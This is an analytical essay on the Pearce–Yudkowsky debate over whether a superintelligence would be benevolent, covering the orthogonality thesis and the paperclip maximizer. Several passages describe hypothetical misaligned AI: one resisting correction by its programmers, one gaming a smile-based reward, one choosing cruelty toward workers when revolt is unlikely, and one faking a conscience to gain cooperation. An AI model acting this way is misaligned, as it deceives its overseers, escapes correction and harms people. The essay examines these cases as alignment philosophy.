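Yudkowsky's chapter gives the fullest argument in Eden and colleagues' volume that benevolence has to be designed into an AI. He begins with the human habit of treating other minds as human. People evolved to understand each other by putting themselves in the other person's place, which works because the two are alike, but they do the same with minds that are quite different. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When people retold the stories, they tended to describe Uncomp as if it could attend to only one thing at a time. Yudkowsky therefore sees empathy as a way to predict similar minds, whereas Pearce hopes to extend it to every mind.

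Yudkowsky also describes old science fiction covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. If someone objects that a giant insect would prefer other insects, the illustrator might answer that the alien will soon realize soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky replies that an alien fond of hard shells has no reason to want that change. Pearce's argument is similar in that he also expects a mind to change what it wants once it becomes acquainted with something. But liking soft skin is a matter of taste, whereas Pearce thinks the urge to stop agony is part of the agony itself.

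Yudkowsky calls it the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy to infer what a machine will do from what it could do. An example is arguing that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, without asking whether it would want to. The same objection applies to people who are sure that AI will cure diseases and to people who are sure it will wipe out humanity. He asks readers not to look for reasons why any powerful optimizer would be friendly. Before the 1960s, he writes, many biologists expected natural selection to produce humane results, but it did not. He thinks a benevolent AI would have to be chosen deliberately, as an engineer chooses one of the few bridge designs that will hold.

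Some people told Yudkowsky that this was hopeless, because an AI that could rewrite its own code could remove any constraint. He answered that being able to change one's goals is different from wanting to. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't now want people to die. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would refuse a pill that made it kind. Yudkowsky expects a machine with bad goals to resist correction, and probably to win once it is cleverer than its programmers, so the goals have to be right beforehand.

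Yudkowsky's example of what could go wrong is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to give machines "unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and gestures, and such happiness would then serve as the reward for more powerful machines. Yudkowsky argued that this might work well as long as a machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, but that a superintelligence might instead fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces if its recognition system counted them as smiles. He supported this with a comparison to an image classifier, which Hibbard disputed. Hibbard had already replaced the proposal in 2004 with one in which people's agreement also trained the machine to recognize happiness.

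Yudkowsky argues that the AI could know people hadn't meant smiley faces and still not act on that knowledge, unless its programmers had also written code that made it care. He thought such code might be possible but very difficult to write. Because "the code is the AI", as he puts it, no separate mind reads the code and hands it back if the programmers made a mistake. This is the institute's clearest printed argument for separating understanding from concern, and it works for machines that get their goals from programmers. Yudkowsky doesn't consider whether a mind that felt other creatures' pain would be an exception.

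### The commentaries

The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh replied that Pearce shared a weakness with believers in machine superintelligence, because both had only faith to support their optimism about some future leap. Pearce's proposal depends on computers that can simulate whole human beings accurately enough to test genetic changes in advance, and Nourbakhsh saw no sign of them. He compared editing one's own genome with robotics in the 1980s, when engineers built simple behaviours first and added more complex ones on top. Each new layer disturbed the ones below, and by the fourth the side effects had overwhelmed the project. He expected people who edited themselves to spend their time repairing the effects of earlier edits. He also expected them to depend on the companies that made the software, which he suggested might offer a discount to anyone whose genome made them recommend a brand of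 root beer at parties.

Nourbakhsh's one objection about value was that permanent happiness would turn into "drudgery". Pearce had an answer, since he wants people to keep feeling better and worse within a much happier range. Nourbakhsh did not discuss empathy. When he summarized full-spectrum superintelligence, he mentioned control over moods and near-omniscience but left out the ability to take other perspectives, on which Pearce's argument for benevolence depends. The engineering objection might still apply to that ability, because giving people a generalized form of mirror-touch synaesthesia could also have side effects.

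Colin Allen, a philosopher who had co-written a book on moral machines, complained that Yudkowsky gave no practical advice. He thought telling engineers to choose the right target and avoid technical errors was like telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He noted that Yudkowsky cited nothing later than 2004, although other people had since proposed quite specific designs for well-behaved machines. He also objected that Yudkowsky skipped ahead to superhuman AI, when the dangers might depend on how it got there, for example on whether it developed from self-driving cars or military robots. Allen seems to have accepted that someone would have to design the benevolence, and only wanted to know how to do it.

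Jordi Vallverdú's reply to Muehlhauser and Helm was the most hostile of the three, and the closest to Pearce's question. He wrote that he could not accept a single idea about ethics in their chapter. He thought ethics came from culture and had no universal foundation, so nobody could discover its true values and program them into a machine. This objection partly fails, because Muehlhauser and Helm had set aside the question of whether morality has a foundation and wanted only to work out what people would value on reflection. But it does count against their hope that those values would converge.

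Vallverdú also objected that they had ignored the body. He argued that a creature's body shapes what it feels, that emotions are a basic part of any rational being, and that machines with different bodies and minds would therefore have their own ethics. Pearce would agree that feeling matters but reject the conclusion. On Vallverdú's view, a superintelligence might have a morality that humans would find unrecognizable. He gave no evidence for this, but if he is right, a feeling machine could be as dangerous as an unfeeling one.

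Allen and Wendell Wallach also replied to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that a chess robot with a simple goal would act like a sociopath fixated on chess. They accused him of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy and said that selfish behaviour was not inevitable, since biologists had found cooperation even among bacteria. Theirs is the only reply in the group to challenge the idea that a rational machine would be antisocial by default. But bacteria cooperate without caring about each other, and a machine that cooperated with partners who could help or punish it might still ignore creatures that could do neither.

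### How much of a debate the book contains

The publisher's page for *Singularity Hypotheses* uses the short replies as a selling point, with Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University praising them for keeping the discussion honest. The editors paired none of the institute's authors with Pearce, according to their contents list, *Essays & Commentary*. Yudkowsky wrote one reply, to a chapter arguing that technological progress is slowing down, and Pearce wrote none.

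In his own chapter, Pearce named the institute and cited Yudkowsky on paperclips and on friendliness to humans. Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser and Helm listed any of his work in their references. The two sides came closest to a direct exchange when both quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that asking whether a machine can think is like asking whether a submarine can swim. Yampolskiy and Fox approved of the remark because they thought what matters to humans is the effect a machine has on them. Pearce disagreed with it because he thought that whether a machine has experiences affects what it can understand.

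Randal Koene, who wanted to copy human minds into computers, made the most direct attack on the institute's plans. He argued that a general AI that can learn and adapt but has an unchanging "friendly" goal is an oxymoron, because learning, or even a stray memory error, would make the goal drift. Yudkowsky's pill example explains why an AI would not want its goals to change, but it doesn't show that the AI could prevent the change. Yudkowsky treated that as an unsolved technical problem.

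In *Book review*, published on the blog Bayesian Investor in August 2013, the reviewer could not tell from Pearce's chapter how he thought a lack of experience would limit a machine. It might make the machine bad at predicting people, or it might leave the machine not caring about its own goals. Pearce had suggested both, but only the first would make a paperclip maximizer less dangerous, because, as Pearce acknowledged, a machine can pursue a goal without caring about it in his sense.

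In the book's opening overview, Pearce, Eden, Steinhart and Moor describe two "very different" scenarios, one in which software improves itself and another in which humans improve themselves, and give each its own part of the book. A reader could easily conclude that Pearce and the institute disagreed only about which would come first. The editors had sent contributors fifteen questions, including what exactly is accelerating and whether anyone could refute the hypothesis. They asked about the consequences of a singularity for society, including its ethics, but never asked whether a more intelligent mind would be kinder.

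Before the overview was written, Pearce asked LessWrong readers whether it should include any important points that were not obvious. Someone suggested using I. J. Good to represent the intelligence explosion, and the overview credits the idea to Good. Pearce worried that readers would miss the difference between Kurzweil and the institute, but the overview never contrasts them by name. It also doesn't mention Pearce's disagreement with the institute about benevolence. The book carries a 2012 copyright, but the electronic edition came out on 3 April 2013 and the hardback ten days later. By then the *Decision Theory FAQ*, where Pearce and Yudkowsky argued directly, had been open for comments for more than a month.

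## Whether a rational agent must weigh everyone's preferences

The longest exchange between Pearce and Yudkowsky began with a textbook example about a restaurant. In the *Decision Theory FAQ*, Muehlhauser and crazy88 imagined Jane choosing a main course at a restaurant where she had never eaten. She knows that monkfish is excellent from a good chef and terrible from a bad one, and that almost any chef can make an edible hamburger, but she doesn't know how good this chef is. The hamburger is better for her than no main course whether the chef is good or bad, so decision theorists say that it "dominates" having no main course. Maximin, a cautious rule that picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours the hamburger over the monkfish.

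Pearce commented that Jane was irrational because she had discounted a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He thought rationality required her to overcome her bias towards herself, her ethnic group and her species, and to adopt a "God's eye point-of-view", taking account of every creature with a perspective of its own. He later explained that his "vegan blood pressure" had risen when he saw a burger-eater treated as a model of rational choice.

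A reader called Larks replied that neither instrumental nor epistemic rationality determines what you should want. Larks wrote that caring about cows might be good, but that it isn't what "rationality" means.

Pearce didn't think every creature should count equally. He would put the interests of a cow, a pig or a human ahead of those of a mosquito, which he considered less sentient. But he objected to ignoring a stronger preference because it belongs to a member of another species, or because one's own weaker preference is more vivid.

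### Self-centredness as an error of perspective

Pearce compared Jane's mistake to believing that the earth is at the centre of the universe. Everything she sees and feels is arranged around her own body, so her appetite seems to matter more than the terror of a cow she will never meet. He thought natural selection gave people this impression because it helped them pass on their genes. A parent, for example, might sacrifice a small distant country rather than lose a child. Pearce thought a theory of ideal choice should have no privileged person, just as physics has no privileged place from which to describe the world.

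He took the phrase "view from nowhere" from the title of a 1986 book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel described how people step back from their own point of view and picture the world with themselves as just one of its inhabitants. Science takes this process a long way, and Nagel thought it mattered in ethics too. He argued that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop.

Nagel's views support Pearce's argument less than Pearce's use of him suggests. Nagel held that people also have reasons of their own, such as personal ambitions, which others need not share. He also defended realism about reasons, the view that some claims about what we have reason to do are true whatever we think. Pearce told Yudkowsky that his argument needed no moral realism. In his view, anyone who understands the world scientifically will see that all first-person facts are equally real, and will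 therefore satisfy the stronger preference. But the cow's fear can be just as real as Jane's hunger without giving Jane a reason to act on it. Nagel did argue for the step from the reality of a feeling to a reason for others to act on it, but his argument relied on the realism that Pearce set aside.

### The hangover and the pension

Pearce's other comparison was with people who neglect their own future. Jane is out drinking with friends and knows that tomorrow she will strongly prefer not to have a hangover. Her desire for another drink is weaker but more immediate, and she gives in to it. Most people would call that irrational. Pearce thought she made the same mistake with the burger, since in both cases she acts on a weak but vivid preference instead of a strong one that she can't feel at the moment.

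GloriaSidorum answered that the cases differ because the drink and the hangover both happen to Jane, so if she wants to maximize her own pleasure, she should stop drinking and eat the burger. When the commenter IlyaShpitser wrote that someone who privileges their own interests is at most "being a bastard", Pearce asked whether a person who steals from their own pension fund is an even bigger bastard, or irrational.

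This comparison is older than the thread. Henry Sidgwick noticed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an egoist who asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's faces a similar question about giving up a present pleasure for a later one. Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that a prudent person sees the present as one time among others, just as an altruistic person sees herself as one person among others. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that self-interest is an unstable halfway position, because it tells people to be neutral between times but not between persons. He also thought that a person's link to herself in forty years was weaker and less important than we suppose. Pearce had this in mind when he said that a thorough follower of Parfit would be less prone to Jane's bias.

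The parallel is a problem for an egoist who thinks prudence is rationally compulsory. It is much less of a problem for Yudkowsky's side, which can reject both requirements. On their account, the pension thief is irrational only if she now cares about being comfortable at seventy. If she doesn't, she has unusual goals, like the man in Parfit's example who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Pearce anticipated this reply, saying that the contents of a single moment would be an "extraordinarily impoverished basis" for a theory of rationality. But a present preference can be about any time, and people who pay into a pension are acting on a present wish about their old age. Sidgwick himself never managed to show that egoism was irrational, and concluded that prudence and benevolence were rival demands of reason.

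The pension example also prompted khafra, another regular, to ask why we treat a whole human life as one agent. We could instead treat each moment as an agent, or each hand, or all sentient beings together. Khafra answered that persons can enter into enforceable contracts and can reproduce, and that agents with these abilities outcompete the alternatives. This explains why we treat a life as one agent, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must limit her concern to her own life. Pearce could accept the whole explanation as one more account of where the bias came from.

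### Which fact does Jane have wrong?

Yudkowsky answered that rationality takes a utility function as input and finds the actions with the highest expected score. The function can be selfish or altruistic, or it can count paperclips. Requiring altruism would exclude many possible agents, but the rest would test hypotheses and avoid the sunk cost fallacy in mostly the same ways as those excluded. Jane, he wrote, "doesn't have any false epistemic beliefs about being special". She correctly answers the question she is asking, which is how to get burgers for Jane rather than what would best satisfy everyone.

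Suppose that a beef burger gives Jane 2 more units of well-being than a vegetarian one would, and that the cow killed to make it loses 500. Pearce would probably accept these proportions, since he thought the difference in pleasure between the two burgers was minimal and having one's throat slit was exceptionally unpleasant. Suppose also that Jill, Pearce's name for Jane's impartial counterpart, is at the next table, and that both women know both figures.

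Jane counts only her own gain, so the burger scores +2 and she orders it. Jill adds everyone's gains and losses, gets 2 − 500 = −498, and orders something else. They agree about how frightened the cow will be and how hard it will struggle. Jane can also agree that the cow's loss is 250 times her gain. Unlike a geocentric astronomer, who eventually makes a wrong prediction about the sky, she makes no wrong prediction about the cow. She is more like someone who draws a map with her own house in the middle, which is accurate as long as she doesn't think the country is centred on her house.

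Pearce replied that Jane does not model the world accurately, because that "would entail grasping and impartially weighing all its first-person perspectives". But weighing a perspective is something Jane does with the knowledge she gains by grasping it. If an accurate model has to include impartial weighing, Pearce has assumed his conclusion in his definition of accuracy.

Pearce could argue in two ways that Jane is making a real error. He could say that she is wrong about what she has reason to do, but then he needs facts about reasons, which look much like the realism he said he could do without. Or he could deny that she knows the second figure. On this view, she knows the number 500 but not what a loss of 500 is like for the cow, and if she did, she would not order beef. When the reader notsonewuser suggested that people represent each other's pain by "(very) lossy compression", like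 a photograph saved at very low quality, Pearce approved of the phrase and added that Jane's representation of her own old age is equally poor.

Kyre tested this answer with "cow satan", a being that has studied slaughter for centuries and lived through it in simulation. It has a better understanding of a cow's wish to live than any cow has, but gives that wish no weight. Pearce said that, as far as he could tell, such a being was impossible. His case against Jane therefore depends on whether anyone who fully knows a pain must be moved by it, and the comparison with geocentrism can't establish that.

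Pearce's argument works better against actual burger-eaters, because most people care about animals a little. Suppose Jane gives the cow's well-being a hundredth of the weight she gives her own. If she has never thought about slaughterhouses and puts the cow's loss at 5, the burger scores 2 − 0.05 = 1.95 and she eats it. Once she learns that the true figure is 500, it scores 2 − 5 = −3 and she doesn't. With these numbers, any weight above 0.004 would lead her to refuse the burger once she knows the true figure. Jane has a fact wrong, and correcting it changes her behaviour without changing her values. The same correction would not change the behaviour of an agent that gives the cow a weight of exactly zero, which is how Yudkowsky described the paperclip maximizer.

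Adding the numbers also assumes that Jill's and the cow's utilities are on the same scale. The utility functions that Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain come from one agent's choices, and multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number changes none of those choices. If you divide the cow's figures by 1,000, it loses 0.5 and still prefers to live, but Jill's total is now 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and she should order the burger. Ordinary decision theory therefore gives no way to tell whose preference is stronger. Kawoomba asked in the thread whether anyone could compare utilities across agents. Pearce needs a common scale, and the natural one for him is how good or bad an experience feels. That is a reasonable choice for a utilitarian, but it isn't part of the theory he was criticizing.

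### Is a point of view an illusion?

Tim Tyler, who argued with Pearce at length, thought a God's-eye view conflicted with physics. Any agent with a body knows less about distant events and has less influence over them, because signals take time to travel. He could hand his neighbour ten dollars and be fairly sure it had arrived, but helping someone on the other side of the world would cost more and be less certain.

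Pearce accepted that an ideal agent need not take account of suffering too far away for her ever to affect, but he said the cow is well within reach. Tyler's point about cost is compatible with impartiality. Jill could give the money to her neighbour because it would do more good there, without thinking that the neighbour matters more.

Pearce and Tyler disagreed more sharply about the word "illusion". Pearce said each of us lives in a virtual world centred on one body, which gives us the false impression of being at the centre of the universe. Tyler answered that a robot would also be at the centre of its world, simply because that is where its sensors are. He added that egoists don't believe other people lack minds, and that most educated people don't believe the universe revolves around them. He preferred to call a camera's picture of the world "incomplete" or "limited".

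Pearce conceded that few people have outright delusions of this kind. He compared the bias to a dreamer's unstated assumption of being awake. He thought that people would reject the belief if they heard it stated, but that the way they treat other creatures suggests they hold it.

That inference is doubtful. A person who eats meat may have an unspoken belief that cows hardly count, or may care more about eating meat, and would behave the same way in either case. As another commenter pointed out, even the most altruistic person sees everything from her own position. Seeing the world this way is therefore compatible with any set of values, and Tyler's argument is the stronger one here.

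### Why the strong would serve the weak

Khafra's main objection was about power. If agents are ranked by their ability to get what they want, the top agent prevails in any conflict, the next gets whatever is compatible with the top agent's preferences, and so on down to the weakest, who get only what no stronger agent objects to. Cows are near the bottom. If Pearce thought that becoming more rational would lead the strong to look after the weak, khafra wanted to know by what mechanism. One possibility was a supreme agent that happened to care about everyone, which khafra called theism. Otherwise, every agent above some level of ability would have to care about weaker ones, and khafra could see nothing that would make them do so.

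Kawoomba thought the ranking was too simple, because a stronger chipmunk can't stop its weaker neighbour from gathering some of the seeds in a forest, and a strong agent may not bother to fight over something it only slightly wants. Khafra agreed that any ranking would have to cover particular preferences as well as agents. The objection still holds after this change, because a cow in a slaughterhouse has no similar way to get what it wants.

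Pearce replied that how an ideal agent should act is a separate question from what would turn us into ideal agents. He then imagined a "Slaveowners' Decision Theory FAQ". He said that, by khafra's reasoning, white slave-owners could leave black slaves' preferences out of their theory of rational choice because the slaves had no power to enforce them. In his example, Jane and Jill own slaves, and both know that the slaves' wish for freedom is stronger than the owners' wish for comfort. Jill frees her slaves, but Jane keeps hers because they have no means of getting what they want. Pearce asked which of the two was the ideal rational agent, and whether khafra was describing rationality or "realpolitik".

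Khafra didn't think people today are any more rational than nineteenth-century plantation owners. A planter who gave his slaves' wishes the same weight as his own might well have ended up more satisfied than one who simply maximized cotton, because humans have a fairly strong drive to help each other. Khafra traced this drive to natural selection, particularly the advantages of helping relatives. A paperclip maximizer designed from scratch would not have it unless somebody built it in.

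The slave-owner case is a good reason not to rely on decision theory for moral guidance. Jane's conduct is monstrous, and a theory under which she counts as rational leaves out something important. But khafra could agree with this and still say that Jane made no error in reasoning. Calling her irrational may even understate the wrong, since people don't usually blame someone for a miscalculation as they would for keeping slaves. Pearce's distinction also doesn't supply the mechanism that khafra asked for. Pearce could reasonably set that question aside while describing an ideal, but not when predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

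### A machine that suffers more than people do

Under Pearce's principle, the strongest preference takes priority, even if it is not a human one. Yudkowsky had said that a paperclip maximizer could understand a person's perspective without being moved by it. Pearce was thinking of a machine with feelings. He accepted that if a shortage of paperclips caused it "superhuman anguish", it would be entitled to put that anguish ahead of human despair, even though paperclips seem an arbitrary thing to care about.

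If eight billion people would each lose 500 units, their total loss is 4 trillion. A machine that would lose 5 trillion by going without our atoms has the stronger claim, so Jill, who adds everything up, would have to let it take them. Robert Nozick used a similar creature, the "utility monster", against utilitarianism in 1974. Pearce was consistent in accepting this result, and Jill might find a less harmful solution, such as altering the machine so that it no longer minds going without the atoms. But the result means that a perfectly impartial superintelligence could be as dangerous to humans as a selfish one. It also has no bearing on the machine Yudkowsky usually described. That machine would take the atoms even though it feels no anguish and so has no claim for Jill to weigh.

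### How much depends on the word "rational"

Tyler complained that it would be "incredibly empowering" to define people with different preferences as deficient in intelligence. He advised Pearce to publish his definition and link to it. Pearce granted that a poll of English speakers or economists would almost certainly go against him, but said that "rationality" was a contested term and that it would be a mistake to build bias into its definition.

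The standard usage of "rational" supports Yudkowsky. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, describe the traditional theory of rational choice in terms that match LessWrong's instrumental rationality. They add that a person's ends must form a ranking that is complete, so that any two options can be compared, and transitive, so that someone who prefers fish to beef and beef to hunger also prefers fish to hunger. Jane can meet both conditions without weighing the cow's preferences.

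Pearce had some excuse for reading more into the word "rational". Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote a textbook by Martin Peterson that calls a decision rational when the agent does "what she has most reason to do". Many philosophers think that an animal's agony is a reason not to cause it, whatever one wants. Pearce conceded that he might have taken the definition of an ideal agent too literally.

If both sides gave up the word "rational", they could agree that Jane is good at getting what she wants and that Jill, unlike Jane, is impartial. Calling Jane irrational would give her no new reason to change her order. A reader, notsonewuser, made this point about burning ants, which notsonewuser admitted was immoral and had since given up. Notsonewuser would refuse a rewired brain that could feel what the ants felt, and saw no reason to be rational if Pearce called that refusal irrational.

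ArisKatsaris told the critics of LessWrong's usage that they were disagreeing about the words "rational" and "understanding". This is mostly correct for "rational". On "understanding", Pearce replied that someone who wants to know what it is like to be a bat wants to know how echolocation feels, which no amount of successful prediction would tell them. The dispute over "understanding" is more than verbal, because Pearce also believed that a mind that knew how it feels to be the cow would act differently from Jane.

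## Whether a paperclip maximizer could understand pain and not care

Yudkowsky replied to this belief mainly by describing a machine that would be an exception to it. Pearce had first imagined a person whom experimenters had made to love paperclips through imprinting, electrodes in the brain's reward centres, indoctrination and perhaps a promise of virgins in the afterlife. The reader Sarokrae objected that such a person really values the pleasure or the virgins. If you moved the electrodes, the interest in paperclips would fade. Yudkowsky's machine would not pursue its goal for pleasure, so changing what gave it pleasure would not remove the goal.

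### How the machine works

Yudkowsky described the machine in the comments under the FAQ by Muehlhauser and crazy88. It has a model of the world, a way of searching through possible actions, and a rule for choosing among them. The model starts by treating simpler descriptions of the world as more probable, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in from the sensors. The search uses the model to predict what each action would lead to. The rule picks the action with the highest expected number of paperclips:

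Score(a) = Σ P(w | a, E) × N(w)

Here *a* is an action, *E* is all the evidence the machine has, and *w* is a full description of one way the world could turn out. P(w | a, E) is the probability of that outcome if the machine takes the action, and N(w) is the number of paperclips in it. The sum covers every possible outcome.

A full description of the world includes everyone's pain. Suppose we divide each outcome into *n*, the number of paperclips, and *s*, all the facts about who suffers and how much. The machine multiplies the probability of each combination by *n* alone. Adding up over all the values of *s* leaves:

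Score(a) = Σ P(n | a, E) × n

The suffering has dropped out. It can still affect the score, but only by changing how many paperclips the machine expects.

Suppose the machine runs a factory with human workers. If it treats them well, it gets 8 million paperclips. If it works them until they are in constant pain, it gets 10 million, or 2 million if they revolt. It knows enough about pain to put the chance of a revolt at 30%. The cruel plan yields an expected 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 million, so the machine treats its workers well. If better locks reduce the chance of a revolt to 10%, the cruel plan yields an expected 9.2 million and the machine switches to it. The two plans yield the same when the chance is 25%. The machine needs to understand the workers' pain to estimate that chance, and the same understanding may help it find ways to lower it.

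A machine that cared about suffering would need a different rule, such as one that scores each outcome *w* as N(w) − k × S(w), where N(w) is the number of paperclips, S(w) is the amount of suffering, and *k* is the weight the machine gives to suffering. For the paperclip maximizer, *k* is zero. New evidence changes the machine's probability estimates, but nothing in its design lets evidence change *k*. The machine could rewrite its own code to make *k* positive, but it would judge that action, like any other, by how many paperclips would result.

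Yudkowsky therefore asked Pearce for a mechanism that would work however a mind is built: "You need some stage at which a fact grabs control of a mind." In this machine, a fact about agony passes from the sensors to the model, then to the predictions, and then to the score. Pearce would have to say at which step *k* stops being zero. He would also have to show that this happens in every possible design, because otherwise a programmer could use a design in which it doesn't.

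Yudkowsky listed three abilities that he thought were enough to make a paperclip maximizer. The machine has to predict how many paperclips an action would produce, find plans that would produce unusually many, and work out which other minds would be good at this. Each is an ability to answer factual questions, and anyone who has a system with these abilities can connect its answers to something that acts on them. To rule out the maximizer, Pearce would have to say that a superintelligence couldn't know the answers.

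*Orthogonality Thesis* was published around 2017 on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out much of the institute's thinking. It makes the argument by supposing that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many of them. They would remember to eat, and they would do scientific research if it helped. Since this planning is possible, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do it without being paid. Under the article's strong version of the thesis, such an agent also needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself.

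The strong version is harder to establish. No real computer could add up every possible outcome, so the formula describes an ideal. According to Arbital, the best designs of early 2017 for agents that reason about their own code still needed impossible amounts of computing time. The article argues that nobody has given a reason why more efficient designs should work for happiness and not for paperclips. This reasonably puts the burden of proof on the other side, but it doesn't prove the strong version. In a discussion attached to the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high if it covered highly efficient minds. His doubts don't help Pearce, because he thought that if some goals turned out not to work in powerful machines, human values were much more likely than paperclips to be among them.

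One reader of the LessWrong thread wondered whether a rational Clippy would have to value reason, and so might eventually notice that making paperclips was silly or immoral. To avoid this, it would have to wall off its goal from the rest of its mind, which the reader thought would be a kind of doublethink. Another reader answered that Clippy would do so if that led to more paperclips, and that this would not involve doublethink. Clippy could know that people call its behaviour immoral, know exactly why, and use this to predict their reactions, without contradicting any of its other beliefs. If people were strong enough to threaten it, Clippy might even give itself a conscience to win their cooperation, perhaps with a hidden urge to change back later.

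### Pearce accepts the unconscious optimizer

Pearce thanked Yudkowsky for the clarification and said that this was how he had originally understood the threat. He accepted the idea of an unconscious machine that turns people into paperclips. Yudkowsky's remark that the machine would grasp a person's first-person perspective had confused him, because he took this to mean that it would know firsthand what agony is like.

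Pearce then asked what would happen if an unconscious optimizer "somehow stumbles upon consciousness". He called this a momentous discovery about the natural world, and couldn't see how a machine that discovered agony could keep its old goals. If it discovered bliss instead, he suggested, it might trade all its paperclips for more bliss. He thought a superior intelligence would be ready to re-examine its basic assumptions when it met surprising evidence.

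Pearce asked how discovering consciousness could leave the machine's "utility function / world-model" unchanged. Yudkowsky's design keeps the two separate, so the discovery could transform the machine's model of the world without changing its utility function. A different kind of discovery could disturb the utility function. In a 2011 paper for the Singularity Institute, Peter de Blanc pointed out that an agent whose goal refers to objects in its old picture of the world needs to reinterpret the goal when it replaces that picture. For example, a machine that learned that solid objects are mostly empty space might have to work out again what counts as a paperclip. But learning that people feel pain gives the machine no reason to reconsider what counts as a paperclip, and even if it did have to reinterpret its goal, it would have no particular reason to reinterpret it as kindness.

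The reader wedrifid suggested that a paperclipper could in principle imagine pain and pleasure but might have no motive to do so. In a reply reprinted in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), Pearce said that someone building a perpetual motion machine "could" also grasp the second law of thermodynamics, but would stop building if they really did. Likewise, he wrote, a paperclipper consumed by unbearable agony would stop making paperclips.

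The inventor stops because the law shows that his project can't succeed, but agony doesn't show that paperclips are impossible to make. Agony might well stop a machine whose pain controlled its behaviour, but a power cut would also stop it, without teaching it anything. If the machine did stop, it would be trying to end its own agony, which it might do without helping anyone else.

The word "stumbles" also needs explaining, because a machine with no capacity for pain would have to rebuild itself to acquire one, and would do so only if it expected more paperclips as a result. Pearce could say that the machine can't foresee what agony would do to it until it has felt some. But it can see that people in agony will give up almost anything to make it stop, which is reason enough for a paperclip maximizer to keep agony from influencing its decisions. It might still acquire feelings by accident,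 and they might then change its goals, but Yudkowsky's argument only requires that some machines could avoid such accidents.

### Modelling a feeling without having it

Pearce's answer exasperated Yudkowsky, who began his next comment with "Aargh!" and then explained what he thought a feeling was. When you are happy, you find happiness attractive, but you can't tell by introspection how your brain makes it attractive. Yudkowsky thought the attraction was an instruction, in your brain's own code, to want more of something. He called such parts of the mind "introspectively opaque" because you follow the instruction without being able to examine it.

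A paperclip maximizer could work out what an instruction in your brain is, what it will make you do, and why you write papers about how happiness is impossible to describe, but it has no circuits that would carry the instruction out. Similarly, someone who studies computer viruses can learn everything a virus would do by examining its code, or by running it on an isolated computer, without letting it take over her own machine. Yudkowsky thought Pearce was demanding that the maximizer let another creature's instructions fully control its behaviour before anyone could say that it understood them.

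Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce's view seems so natural. People imagine a mind that knows what happiness is by remembering their own happiness, and the memory includes the attraction they felt. A mind without that attraction then seems to be missing some knowledge. If Yudkowsky is right, people would have this impression whether or not the mind was ignorant of anything, so the impression isn't good evidence. It could still be correct, though, and he gave little evidence for his theory that happiness is an instruction. He allowed that readers might reject the theory's details, and asked them only not to be confident of the opposite when they didn't know why happiness feels so compelling. Even this modest point counts against Pearce, who had said that a mind couldn't fully understand agony and be indifferent to it.

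Much of this debate depends on what knowledge is. Yudkowsky held that a mind knows more when it can rule out more ways the world might be, and that its knowledge shows in its predictions. A maximizer that could predict everything you will ever do or say about your pain would never be surprised by it, so he concluded that there was "nothing left for it to understand". The reader whowhowho objected that the maximizer might learn that a certain stimulus produces a certain response without learning that pain hurts. Accurate prediction could then be necessary for full understanding but not sufficient.

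This objection is fair, and it resembles a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. Many people think she learns something when she first sees red. If so, a machine that only predicts pain may also be missing something. But seeing red gives Mary no new goal. Pearce would say agony is different because an urge to stop it is part of the experience. In that case the urge is what would change the machine's behaviour, and Pearce still has to show why a mind can't know about the urge without having it.

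Yudkowsky compared the maximizer's position with his own as a novelist. He said he knew exactly why the villain of his Harry Potter fan fiction wanted to kill people, and could write persuasively about how irresistible the urge felt, yet he had no wish to kill anyone. The comparison shows that someone can describe a motive in detail without sharing it, but not that he knew how the urge felt, because he had invented the villain and nobody could contradict him. He admitted that he didn't understand any real killer as perfectly.

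Pearce claimed that highly sociable minds would understand Clippy, the paperclip maximizer, better than Clippy understood them. A reader responded with a story about a Clippy that was useless with machinery and worked as a village psychotherapist and life coach, giving people good advice in exchange for handmade paperclips. This Clippy obviously understood people well in one sense. The reader also couldn't see what Pearce's comparison had to do with cruelty. Even if sociable minds understand Clippy better than it understands them, Clippy might understand enough about suffering to cause it.

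### The psychopath

The reader shminux thought psychopaths were human counterexamples. He said they understand very well what other people feel, and may be better than most at reading them, but they don't empathize and use what they know to manipulate people. A paperclip maximizer could do the same.

Pearce first replied that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit, because they show no sign of realizing that their apparent importance is an illusion of perspective. shminux said that psychopaths would probably disagree and might call their lack of empathy an advantage. In his view, they may know perfectly well that others have feelings and still put themselves first. He accused Pearce of changing his criteria to exclude any mind that didn't fit his claim.

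In a later reply, also reprinted on HedWeb, Pearce conceded that a psychopath can often predict other people's behaviour better than they can themselves, and can know that his victims suffer. He thought this was one reason humans can build slaughterhouses and death camps. But he maintained that if a psychopath could represent someone else's experience "as though it were literally his own", like a mirror-touch synaesthete with a wider range, he couldn't wantonly hurt that person, because it would be like hurting himself.

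After this concession, the dispute shifts from whether psychopaths know that others suffer to whether they can share the suffering, and what they would do if they did. Some experiments bear on this, though most came after the exchange.

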